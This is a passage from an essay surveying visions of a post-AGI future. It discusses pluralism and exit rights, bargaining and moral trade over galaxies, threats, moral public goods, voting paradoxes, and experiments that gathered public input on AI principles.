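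Real communities interfere with one another, moving between them is difficult, and some try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick therefore wants a central authority to protect people's rights, including the right to leave, and to do very little else. A community's rules can be as strict as its members will accept, so a commune may forbid private property. He also expects people to learn from the framework. If people can leave, bad communities will empty and others can copy the ones that last, so planners don't have to get an ideal society right in advance.

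The blogger Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Factions that have been fighting over one country settle separate islands and govern them as they like, while a central government prevents wars between islands and makes sure people can leave. Ordinary liberalism lets people do as they please if they harm nobody, but that doesn't help someone who wants to live in a town without advertising, since the neighbours are free to put up billboards. People who want to ban advertising can do so on their own island without binding anyone who objects.

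According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, liberals of this sort would apply the ban on domination even to a superintelligence that was confident it had found the correct values. They wouldn't mind if everyone freely chose the same way of life, because they object to coercion and don't value variety for its own sake.

A total utilitarian will object that most of these communities would waste their resources. One answer is that liberty limits what anyone may do in pursuit of the good, whether or not respecting it leads to the best outcome. Another is that twenty communities with different ideals are more likely to include a nearly perfect one than a single ideal imposed everywhere is to be nearly perfect. But if value is linear in resources, one excellent community with a twentieth of the universe makes the future worth only about a twentieth of what it could have been, unless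 the communities trade.

### Sharing a much larger pie

The engineer Eric Drexler uses the word *Paretotopia* for a future in which advanced technology makes almost everyone much better off by their own standards. Drexler argues that the prospect of such a future should change how rivals behave now, because when wealth is about to grow enormously, getting a bigger share of it matters much less than reaching it safely.

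For example, suppose that two blocs are equally rich, and that each values every doubling of its own wealth equally. If they fight, the winner takes half of the loser's wealth and the same amount from smaller countries, so the winner's wealth doubles and the loser's halves. Without growth, a bloc gains one doubling if it wins and loses one if it is defeated, so it will fight if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. Now suppose that wealth is about to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. Peace gives each bloc ten doublings and victory gives eleven, but a defeated bloc still loses one because it misses out on the growth. A bloc should now fight only if its chance of winning is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

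*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds two conditions. First, deals must be easy to make and enforce. Many fail today because finding partners, negotiating and enforcing the terms cost too much, and AI agents could remove most of that cost by acting as cheap, tireless representatives. Second, defending what one has must take fewer resources than seizing what others have, or a peaceful group will be an easy victim.

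The result also depends on how the blocs value wealth. If twice the wealth is always twice as good, they will fight if the odds are roughly even, however fast the economy grows. A bloc that mainly wants to be richer than its rival has even less reason to share. Both blocs also have to expect the growth before it arrives. Otherwise, they may compete for position during the years when AI is making a decisive advantage possible.

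### Trading across moral views

Differences in values can make sharing even more attractive. In "Moral Trade" (2015), Ord gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. Paul stops eating meat, and in return Victoria gives part of her income to a charity for the poor. Each thinks the world is better for the exchange. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Forethought expects superintelligence to help with trust by making contracts that nobody can break, and to find many bargains that people would miss.

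In Forethought's central example, which is much larger, most people have ordinary moral views and regard a common-sense utopia as nearly ideal, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The majority turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and the utilitarians fill the rest with as much wellbeing as possible. The utilitarians give up only one galaxy, so they get 99.999999995 per cent of what they could have had. The majority already have nearly everything they want, so a second galaxy would add very little.

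The utilitarians might manage this even if they started with a small share of the resources. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The millionaire owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could buy most of the coins, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. People also differ in patience and attitude to risk, so someone who wants benefits soon could sell a claim on distant galaxies to someone willing to wait, or to someone willing to gamble that aliens haven't already settled them.

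*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, proposes dividing space into shells around the Earth to satisfy different values. Its reasoning is that *mundane* values, such as raising children, being admired and looking after holy places, need only modest resources close to home, while *exotic* values, such as maximising total wellbeing, can use any amount of matter anywhere. The innermost shell is today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. In successive shells further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies, and live in simulations. The outermost shells may contain nothing that a present-day human would recognise as valuable. Most people have both kinds of values, so the division could also be a compromise between one person's own values.

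The essay uses a small model to show how much each side gains. In the model, x and y are the shares of nearby and distant resources, respectively, that go to exotic values.

mundane value = 100 × (1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic value = x + 100 × y

If the two sides split everything equally, each gets 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100, or about 99 per cent of the maximum.

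The essay also considers dividing time, with mundane values in charge for the first million years and exotic values afterwards. It favors dividing space, because under a division of time, people's descendants on Earth would eventually be told that their time was over.

*Stratified Utopia* gives this outcome about a 5 per cent chance, the product of four rough estimates: 75 per cent that resources go to whoever values them most, 50 per cent that both kinds of values have comparable influence when resources are divided, 45 per cent that the two kinds still favour different resources by then, and 30 per cent that the division lasts. The third estimate is low because mundane values might come to require vast resources too. Someone who tells an AI to make as much money as possible has given it a reason to acquire galaxies. People who want to outrank their neighbours might also want galaxies, although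 the essay suggests that they would compete over expensive things, and distant galaxies would be cheap.

A commenter objects that some people's utopias are intolerable to others. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of horrible suffering can't compromise with someone who thinks life managed by AI is a kind of torture. The reply is that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about quantity, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. This is plausible for most of them, but it doesn't help with goods that can't be divided. The essay concedes that some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if it replaced the al-Aqsa Mosque. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* mentions a lottery as the standard answer to such conflicts, but nobody has explained how to run one that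 the losers would respect.

### When both sides want the same galaxies

The Milky Way bargain works because one side is easy to satisfy. Two groups gain much less from trade if both value each additional galaxy as much as the last and want to use the galaxies differently.

Imagine that a hedonist and a lover of freedom own one galaxy each. If the hedonist fills one with bliss and the lover of freedom fills the other with freedom, each gets one galaxy's worth of value. But perhaps they can design a society that is 90 per cent as blissful as possible and 90 per cent as free as possible. If they build it in both galaxies, each gets 1.8 galaxies' worth. Forethought calls such a society a *hybrid good*. In this case, both owners do better with a hybrid if it scores above 50 per cent on both scales.

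Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect hybrid of two groups' ideals could only double what each group has. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups with different standards to find one arrangement of matter that each considered nearly ideal.

The hybrid may also be poor. If a few uses of matter are far more efficient than all others, as Forethought suspects, the best use for the hedonist might be a tiny mind that feels bliss but does not think, while the best use for someone who values wisdom might be quite different. A compromise that scored only 10 per cent on each scale would give each side 0.2, so both would do better to use their resources separately and get 1 each.

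Groups whose values seem similar can find it harder to trade than groups whose values seem far apart. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no single act can honour both. Annie can probably make a better bargain with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with Bob, because the same land can hold both a forest and a temple.

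Without a good hybrid, each linear view gets roughly the share of the universe it started with. Altruists might get a large share of the galaxies, because very few people today have ambitions on a cosmic scale and those who do tend to be altruists. But that share could shrink, because very rich people may develop private wants that never level off, and others may adopt linear views of many kinds after reflection. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences will be altruistic. Even if all those altruists agreed and were right, controlling 1 per cent of the galaxies would leave the future far from mostly great by their standards.

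### Threats

Bargaining can also make the world worse. Bob cares about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. Bob then either loses the galaxies or risks Alice carrying out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, a regret that someone making an ordinary trade doesn't have.

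Forethought estimates the damage if groups spend 1 per cent of all resources carrying out threats in the worst possible way for the victims. If a given amount of resources can do as much harm as good, the future loses 1 point because those resources do no good and another because they do harm, so its score falls from 100 to 98. If harm weighs 100 times as much as good, the score is 99 − 100, or −1, which is worse than extinction. Harm could weigh that much because suffering is morally worse than happiness is good, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce.

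Forethought then asks under which moral views trade and compromise could still be expected to produce a mostly-great future. The answer depends on whether a view puts a ceiling on value, whether it subtracts the bad from the good before applying that ceiling, and how heavily it weighs the bad.

| Moral view | If some threats are carried out | If nobody can carry out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, good and bad netted, similar weights | Likely | Likely |
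| Ceiling, good and bad netted, bad weighs far more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, similar weights | Unlikely without a hybrid good | Unlikely without a hybrid good |
| Linear, bad weighs far more | Unlikely | Unlikely without a hybrid good |

The right-hand column may overstate how well a divided future does on views that count good and bad separately. On some of these views, misery in one star system is enough to halve the value of the universe. Among billions of independent communities, at least one would probably create that much misery for its own reasons, without threatening anyone.

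The law could prohibit threats, as most countries already prohibit blackmail and extortion, but Forethought doubts that lawyers can objectively define what counts as a threat. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if she finds that distressing, and a clever threat could look much the same. Forethought is also unsure whether every group would agree to a strict law, or whether the law would last.

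Tobias Baumann, a researcher on the prevention of suffering, has proposed *surrogate goals*. Bob would arrange for his AI to care as much about preventing something harmless, such as a platinum sphere of a particular size, as about preventing cruelty. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody would suffer if she did. This could prevent the worst outcomes, but only if Alice believed that Bob's AI cared about the sphere, and she could still extort galaxies from him.

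Forethought says that it hasn't studied threats closely, and that researchers hesitate to publish on them because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them. Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is realistic. Still, the potential harm is so great on so many views that Forethought would try hard to prevent threats, even if that required considerable sacrifices. It would also make sure that views which are easy to satisfy get the small share they need for a near-best future by their standards.

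### Goods that everyone values a little

Owners of separate galaxies could also waste most of the future without quarrelling, if each spent everything on private projects. Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* illustrates this with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants, in which each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Each noble cares as much about all the peasants together as about themselves, and so a million times less about any single peasant. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a coin does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble.

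By their own standards, a noble would therefore lose 100 times more than they gain by giving away a coin, so they keep it. But if every noble gives a coin, the peasants get a thousand coins, and each noble gains ten times what they lose. All the nobles would therefore vote for a tax, even though none of them would donate. Feeding the peasants is a *moral public good*, something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody wants to pay for alone.

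Forethought's 2026 article gives an example in which a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a placeholder for whatever they all value, perhaps civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as consensium and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Acting separately, they would all choose simulations. If they all chose consensium instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which would make them a thousand times better off.

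A second model includes ordinary needs and compares three ways of organising society. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025 × y + 0.000000000005 × g

where x is what that person spends on basic goods, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium.

| | Basic goods | Self-simulations | Consensium |
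|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, full coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, people spend $400 each on basic goods, because beyond that another dollar brings more satisfaction if spent on simulations. With coordination, a person who agrees to spend one more dollar on consensium causes everyone else to do the same. The resulting 10 billion dollars of spending gives that person 0.05 units of satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar of simulations would. Each person therefore spends only $100 on basic goods and the rest on consensium.

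These gains are largest for people with linear preferences, who gain least from hybrid goods. They also suggest that people's selfishness may not matter much, provided that they all care at least slightly about the same thing and can coordinate. A commenter on *Moral public goods* doubts that people share such a concern. If they really valued a world without poverty, the commenter argues, they would try harder to coordinate, so perhaps donors mainly want to see themselves as good people. Another replies that people already coordinate through taxation, which works because it is compulsory.

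So dispersed owners would probably underfund what they all value, and spreading resources widely does no good without a way to coordinate. With some preferences, it can even reduce spending on the common good. Suppose ten people share 100 units of wealth, and each wants 5 units for private use before spending anything on the common good. Together they would spend 50 on the common good, whereas a single owner with the same preferences would keep 5 and spend 95. Coordination might not help either. Few donors today give a larger share of their income when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought, so a huge discount on consensium might not persuade people to buy more of it.

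Forethought's preferred solution is to spread power widely under a government that can tax everyone to fund goods they vote for. Here the bargaining argument conflicts with the liberal one, because Nozick's central authority may tax people to protect their rights but not to fund other people's idea of a good universe, even if nearly everyone shares that idea a little.

Voluntary contracts would avoid the conflict, but Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to design one that works. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person is stubborn or absent-minded. If it needs only 90 per cent, people can hope that enough others will sign without them. Suppose one of the million galaxy owners expects turnout to be anywhere between 85 and 95 per cent. The chance that this owner's signature is decisive is about 1 in 100,000. Being decisive would be worth 900 galaxies of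 simulations, so signing brings an expected gain of 0.009 of a galaxy, against a roughly even chance of losing a whole one. People could also cheat by altering their own minds so that they no longer cared about consensium and had no reason to contribute.

Some decision theorists propose another solution. If the universe contains vast numbers of people who reason as I do, my choice is evidence about theirs, even though I can't influence them. If I choose consensium, many of them probably do too, and if I free-ride, they probably free-ride as well. This idea, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, would give even a world dictator a reason to fund widely shared goods. But it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, so relying on it would be risky.

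The goods that people fund together might not be the best ones. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundredth as much as self-simulations, and consensium a ten-thousandth as much. Joining a billion other nationalists gives this person 10 million units of value per unit spent, while joining all 10 billion people to fund consensium would give only 1 million. People might also coordinate to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave most of space empty. Forethought expects the benefits to outweigh such cases, since most people's values aren't directly opposed.

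### Enforcing the right to leave

Liberal pluralism depends on people being able to leave their communities, and someone has to protect them when they try. If a community's rulers control a superintelligence, they can easily stop an ordinary person from leaving. An outside authority must therefore be able to overrule every community, and *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that nobody can have a right to leave that authority.

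Defenders can answer that the same is true of any liberal state, which lets people leave churches and marriages but not the law. But a single authority over all inhabited space would have far more power than a state, and if it abused that power, it might have no neighbours and no limit on how long it lasted. Pluralists could give it a very narrow mandate, or divide its powers among several bodies that watch one another, but they would still have to trust the enforcer not to become the kind of tyranny it was meant to prevent.

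Distance adds another difficulty. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so an authority on Earth would not learn that someone was imprisoned there until about 2.5 million years later. Each expedition would have to carry its own enforcers from the start, probably AI systems, and nobody could correct them quickly if they went wrong. Anyone who left for another galaxy would also find that their destination had been changing for millions of years since they chose it.

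People have to know about other communities before they can choose to join them. *Stratified Utopia* proposes *firewalls* between its shells, so that people on Earth could keep caring about their jobs and families without hearing that distant beings were living far better lives. The essay admits that this seems unjust to those inside. It suggests moving people outwards when they die, if they would want that on reflection, or making copies of them to live in another shell. But people who learn of the alternatives only after death have had no exit right during their lives. A pluralist who relies on consent would have to give up the firewalls, or let people choose whether to live behind them and look outside whenever they liked.

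### Children and created minds

Children don't choose the community they are born into, and Nozick admits that they are a harder case than adults. He says that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, but some communities would regard that as an attack on their way of life. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, because further schooling threatened the community's religion. Justice Douglas objected that the Court should also have asked what the children wanted.

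An authority that protects children's ability to leave their community has to decide how much education they need and at what age they may go against their parents' wishes. Any answer favours some ways of life over others, even if pluralists keep the required minimum small, for instance literacy and honest information about life elsewhere.

Created minds are an even harder case for the right to exit, because a community could design digital servants that love serving and never want to leave. Even with a perfectly secure right to leave, they would stay under a bad king whom Nozick's imaginary subjects would abandon.

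Liberals can reply that creating a mind isn't a private matter, because it affects somebody else, so the central authority should set rules for it. The authority might forbid communities to create minds that suffer or that are unable to consider leaving. It might also require creators to give each new mind enough computing power to live elsewhere, since a digital person can't leave without hardware to run on. These rules seem reasonable, but they assume answers to questions the framework was supposed to leave to each community, such as which systems are conscious and whether contented servitude is wrong. If the authority doesn't answer them, the victims may have no way to complain.

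### Unequal shares and fast growth

Bargaining makes the most of the shares people start with, but it doesn't make those shares fair. In the model in *Stratified Utopia*, a very unequal start can still lead to an excellent result for the weaker side. Suppose the exotic side begins with 90 per cent of both nearby and distant resources. Its share is worth 90.9 to it, and the mundane side's share is worth 10.1 to the mundane side. If they then agree that the mundane side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets everything distant, both end up with 100.

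But the stronger, exotic side doesn't have to offer that deal. It could demand all the distant resources and almost 90 per cent of the nearby ones, and the mundane side would be no worse off than before. Compared with the generous deal, the exotic side would gain less than 1 point and the mundane side would lose about 90. If the exotic side began with more than about 99 per cent of everything, even the generous deal would leave it worse off than no deal. The poorest groups would then depend on goodwill or on rules that limit what the powerful may demand.

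Population growth can upset a division that began fairly. Two communities start with a million digital people each, and one doubles its population every year while the other stays the same size. After ten years, the first has just over a billion people. If every person has an equal claim on resources, the first community is entitled to 99.9 per cent of them, and the second loses nearly all of its original share without any violence. If each community instead keeps its original half, each member of the larger one has about a thousandth of what a member of the smaller one has, though none of them chose to be born there.

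A compromise would give each community a fixed share, require it to provide for the people it creates, and reserve some territory for those who leave. Communities could still lose members to more attractive rivals, which liberals accept as long as people choose freely. It is less clear how liberals should judge a community that designs its ideas to be irresistible, or competition that favours whoever most wants to expand.

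A commenter on *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier*, a forum post about giving each person their own utopia, suggests that an aligned superintelligence could give everyone an equal share of computing power instead of leaving people to bargain. People could then use their share to build whatever virtual worlds they liked. This would protect people with little bargaining power from a bad deal, but only if those who controlled the superintelligence agreed to it.

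People with different values might be more willing to agree on how to divide the future early on. Forethought points out that people who don't yet know what they will want after reflection have reason to accept rules that treat many outcomes well. Most people today would also be satisfied with a modest fortune, whereas people who already had one might bargain hard for every extra galaxy. Before trading, though, they would have to decide whether equal shares means one share per person, per community or per moral view.

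## The view that a fair public procedure should decide

People who plan to divide the future still need someone to set the terms. Some political philosophers think that how people make such decisions matters in itself. On their view, a future can be wrong because of how people chose it, however good its contents.

Suppose the directors of a company secretly instruct a superintelligence to fill the nearby galaxies with free and happy societies. Now suppose instead that people everywhere debate for decades, hold a vote and end up with exactly the same societies. A total utilitarian would consider the two outcomes equally good apart from the delay. People who hold the procedural view think the directors wronged everyone else, much as parents wrong an adult daughter by choosing her husband, even if the marriage is happy.

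This view is compatible with limits on what a fair vote can justify. For example, a majority that voted under fair rules to enslave everyone else would still be doing wrong. Gabriel holds that AI systems with an important public role must be justifiable to the public, but must also support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

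Gabriel argues that someone who discovered the true morality probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold very different beliefs about how to live. Building that morality into powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair while keeping their own beliefs, and describes three ways to find them.

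One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because rights have a good record of protecting welfare, and there are arguments for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But people agree most widely about what nobody may do to a person, such as inflict violence, and that agreement offers little guidance on which of the remaining futures to pursue. People can also endorse the same principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics codes, which converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but differed substantially over their meaning.

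Rawls also proposed the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want opportunities for human control, and might insist that it benefit the world's poorest people. They would also be wary of letting the majority decide which religions to tolerate, because they might belong to a tiny religious minority. However, nobody is behind the veil, so philosophers have to work out what people there would choose, and they disagree. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average wellbeing.

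The third way is to combine the views people actually hold, by voting or some other rule. Gabriel thinks democratic methods can add legitimacy, because people themselves have endorsed the principles. But Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, which may contain serious mistakes.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make fairness part of the definition of alignment. They argue that the standards many developers propose, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and don't justify the system to the people it affects. They think developers should align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. It seems to follow that a polite, truthful assistant could still be misaligned if the people it affected had no fair say in its principles.

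### The will of humanity

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, apply a similar idea to every powerful system, from governments to a possible superintelligence. They believe humanity should keep and expand its power to choose its own future, so the most powerful systems should serve the *will of humanity*. They define this as the set of every living person's considered preferences among possible futures, the ones that would guide that person's actions.

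They picture this will as an enormous table with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as a wish, a moral principle or a video of an imaginary city. Each cell records how well the item fits that person's will. A possible future's value to someone is the sum of their scores, each multiplied by how far the future achieves that item. If Maria gives "nobody goes hungry" a score of 10 and "people settle other stars" a score of −4, a future that fully achieves the first and half achieves the second is worth 10 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 to her.

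The table shows what each person wants, but not how to decide when people want different things. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a decision requires a rule for combining the rows, and they leave the choice of rule open.

Nobody could fill in the table either. If every person on Earth contributed one item and then did nothing but judge items for a year, at ten seconds each, they would complete 0.04 per cent of the cells. Finishing would take more than 30 lifetimes. AI could predict the missing answers, but then most of the "will of humanity" would be an AI's guess about what people want, with the same risks as extrapolating their volitions.

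### Assemblies and voting cycles

A citizens' assembly, one of the mini-publics that Leike wanted language models to imitate, avoids the need to ask everyone. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), organisers usually invite between 10,000 and 30,000 people at random, then hold a second lottery to select a group that matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender and social class. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) says that assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. It cites evidence that people who deliberate learn a good deal, and that citizens are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. But the second lottery can't correct for everything, because people who accept the invitation may care more about politics than those who ignore it.

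Even a perfectly representative assembly has to turn many opinions into one decision. Suppose an assembly with three equal groups must choose whether to settle the distant galaxies with human communities, leave them as a nature reserve, or fill them with blissful machines.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Settle | Reserve | Machines |
| B | Reserve | Machines | Settle |
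| C | Machines | Settle | Reserve |

Groups A and C prefer settlement to a reserve, so settlement wins that vote by two to one. Groups A and B prefer a reserve to machines, so a reserve wins by the same margin. But B and C prefer machines to settlement, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the assembly votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option held back until the last round always wins. The person who sets the order of the votes can therefore decide what happens to the galaxies, even without voting.

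A better voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into a single collective ranking without cycles. Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options.
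- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Majority rule works without cycles when there are only two options, or when everyone can place the options along the same line. If an assembly is choosing whether to settle 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the galaxies, and each member prefers options closer to their own ideal, the favourite of the member in the middle beats every alternative. The theorem doesn't show that the will of the people is an illusion or that all voting systems are equally bad, though people sometimes read it that way.

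The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A rule that measures how strongly people feel can avoid Arrow's result, but it requires comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that people could also gain influence by exaggerating. Most practical voting rules give up Arrow's second condition instead, so adding or removing an unpopular option can change the winner. That is tolerable in many elections, but it gives considerable power to whoever decides which futures are on the ballot.

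### When the majority bans what a minority values most

A majority vote can also choose an option that does more harm than good. This familiar problem is separate from Arrow's theorem and can arise with only two options. Suppose that 60 people find it distasteful to upload human minds to computers, while another 40 see uploading as their only hope of avoiding death. A ban would benefit each member of the majority by 1 unit and harm each member of the minority by 10. It passes by 60 votes to 40, although the total loss of 400 units exceeds the total gain of 60.

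The society could require a two-thirds majority for any ban, which would protect the 40. But that rule would also protect 40 people who wanted to keep owning conscious machines. A list of rights would be more selective, as would a right for the minority to leave and upload themselves elsewhere, but somebody would still have to decide which rights to list.

A fair procedure could also leave some decisions to chance. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, argues for some randomness, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A weighted lottery would give the minority a real chance of getting its way. This seems more attractive for frequent decisions, where luck can even out, than for a single draw that settles the use of a galaxy for ever.

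### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom has suggested a *moral parliament* for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the person does whatever the delegates would agree on after bargaining and voting.

Suppose that a theory of rights has 45 seats, total utilitarianism has 35 and an environmental theory has 20. The utilitarians and environmentalists agree to vote together so that the utilitarians get the distant galaxies and the environmentalists get a wilder Earth. With 55 votes they win on both issues, and the rights delegates get nothing. Bostrom's remedy is to imagine that the delegates believe a proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the proposal with the most votes actually wins. The utilitarians and environmentalists would then believe they had a 45 per cent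 chance of losing, so they would have a reason to offer the rights delegates something, such as a ban on creating minds that cannot refuse to work.

A society could use such a parliament too, but it would have to agree on how to allocate the seats. It could allocate them by how many people believe each theory, although most people don't hold one. Or it could go by how plausible experts find each theory. It would also have to decide whether ten varieties of utilitarianism count as one theory or ten. Gabriel points out that people who reach a conclusion this way still have to justify it to others who would have given the theories different weights. A moral parliament may therefore be better at helping an assembly think than at giving its decisions authority.

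### Experiments with public input

AI developers and researchers have tested several small procedures on real people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project involving the AI company Anthropic, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

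To avoid a tyranny of the majority, the researchers chose statements with support across groups rather than those with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups of people with similar opinions, and a statement's score was the share of one group likely to agree multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300. A statement that appeals to 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second has 69 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. One that appeals to 70 per cent of each group has almost the same overall support but scores 0.49. To qualify, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, equivalent to 85 per cent support in both groups.

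The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other using Anthropic's own. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

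*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this by giving the smaller group a strong influence. But with only two groups, it can't do much for a minority of twenty people whose views differ from everyone else's. Agreement on principles also leaves a lot undecided. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that the people who apply such principles when they rate a model's answers have too much discretion and face too little scrutiny. An assembly that resolved to "respect all minds" would similarly leave most of the decision to whoever interpreted the phrase.

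A team at Google DeepMind tested AI as a mediator with a system called the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system calculates which statement would win an election. The members then vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

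In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also often moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues report that the first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more than a proportional share.

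The group found similar results with a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes this "virtual citizens' assembly", which discussed nine questions of public policy in three weekly one-hour sessions. Unlike a real assembly, the virtual assembly had no fact-finding or expert testimony. A critique in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. This concern is reasonable when people send their opinions to a machine, because they may approve of the same paragraph without learning to trust one another.

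For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the company's published rules, and the two agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most on political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The company adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It admits it didn't check the final proposals with the participants, who had judged each behaviour without weighing it against other goals.

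A larger experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), was designed to separate the effect of AI from the effect of stopping to think. Before discussing a policy in groups of three, people reflected on it with an AI, reflected on it alone or watched an unrelated video. Of the 1,465 people recruited, 1,173 ended up in groups where everyone finished. Keeping a representative sample together for months would be hard, given that this short online study lost a fifth of its participants.

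These experiments concerned how chatbots should behave or what present-day governments should do. Participants did not have to make a permanent choice about digital minds or other galaxies. They knew the subjects fairly well, and others could correct a bad decision later. Broad agreement that a chatbot should be honest is therefore very weak evidence that people would agree on a long-run future for civilisation.

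### Who has standing

Gabriel and Laura Weidinger, also of Google DeepMind, write in the Nautilus article *Who should make the rules that govern AI?* that everyone AI will affect should have a say in its principles. Nearly all the people affected by a choice about the long-run future haven't been born. Korinek and Balwit want AI to take account of everyone it affects, but only "to the extent that society views this as desirable", which lets current members of society decide who else counts.

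Konya and colleagues include only living humans in their table, although they regard this as an open question. Living people can care about their descendants, but Gabriel expects that concern to weaken for more distant descendants. Guardians could speak for future people instead. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them.

It is hard to say how many votes guardians for future people should have. If Bostrom is right about how many people space could support, future people could outnumber the living by trillions to one. If everyone's vote counted equally, the guardians would have practically all the votes and the living would have no influence. Any smaller share would have to be justified by something other than equality. The guardians also couldn't find out what future people want, because that depends on which future is chosen.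 A population of blissful machines would presumably approve of the choice that led to it, and so would a population of human settlers.

The veil of ignorance doesn't avoid this difficulty. People who know that they will exist, but not when, have reason to want a high average standard of living, even if the population is small. People who might never exist have reason to want a large population. Deciding who is behind the veil therefore reopens the dispute in population ethics that the veil was supposed to help settle.

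Animals can't vote, but a delegate could represent their interest in avoiding suffering without having to guess their views on policy. Digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, but they might also multiply until they held most of the votes, and their makers could design them to hold opinions that suit the makers.

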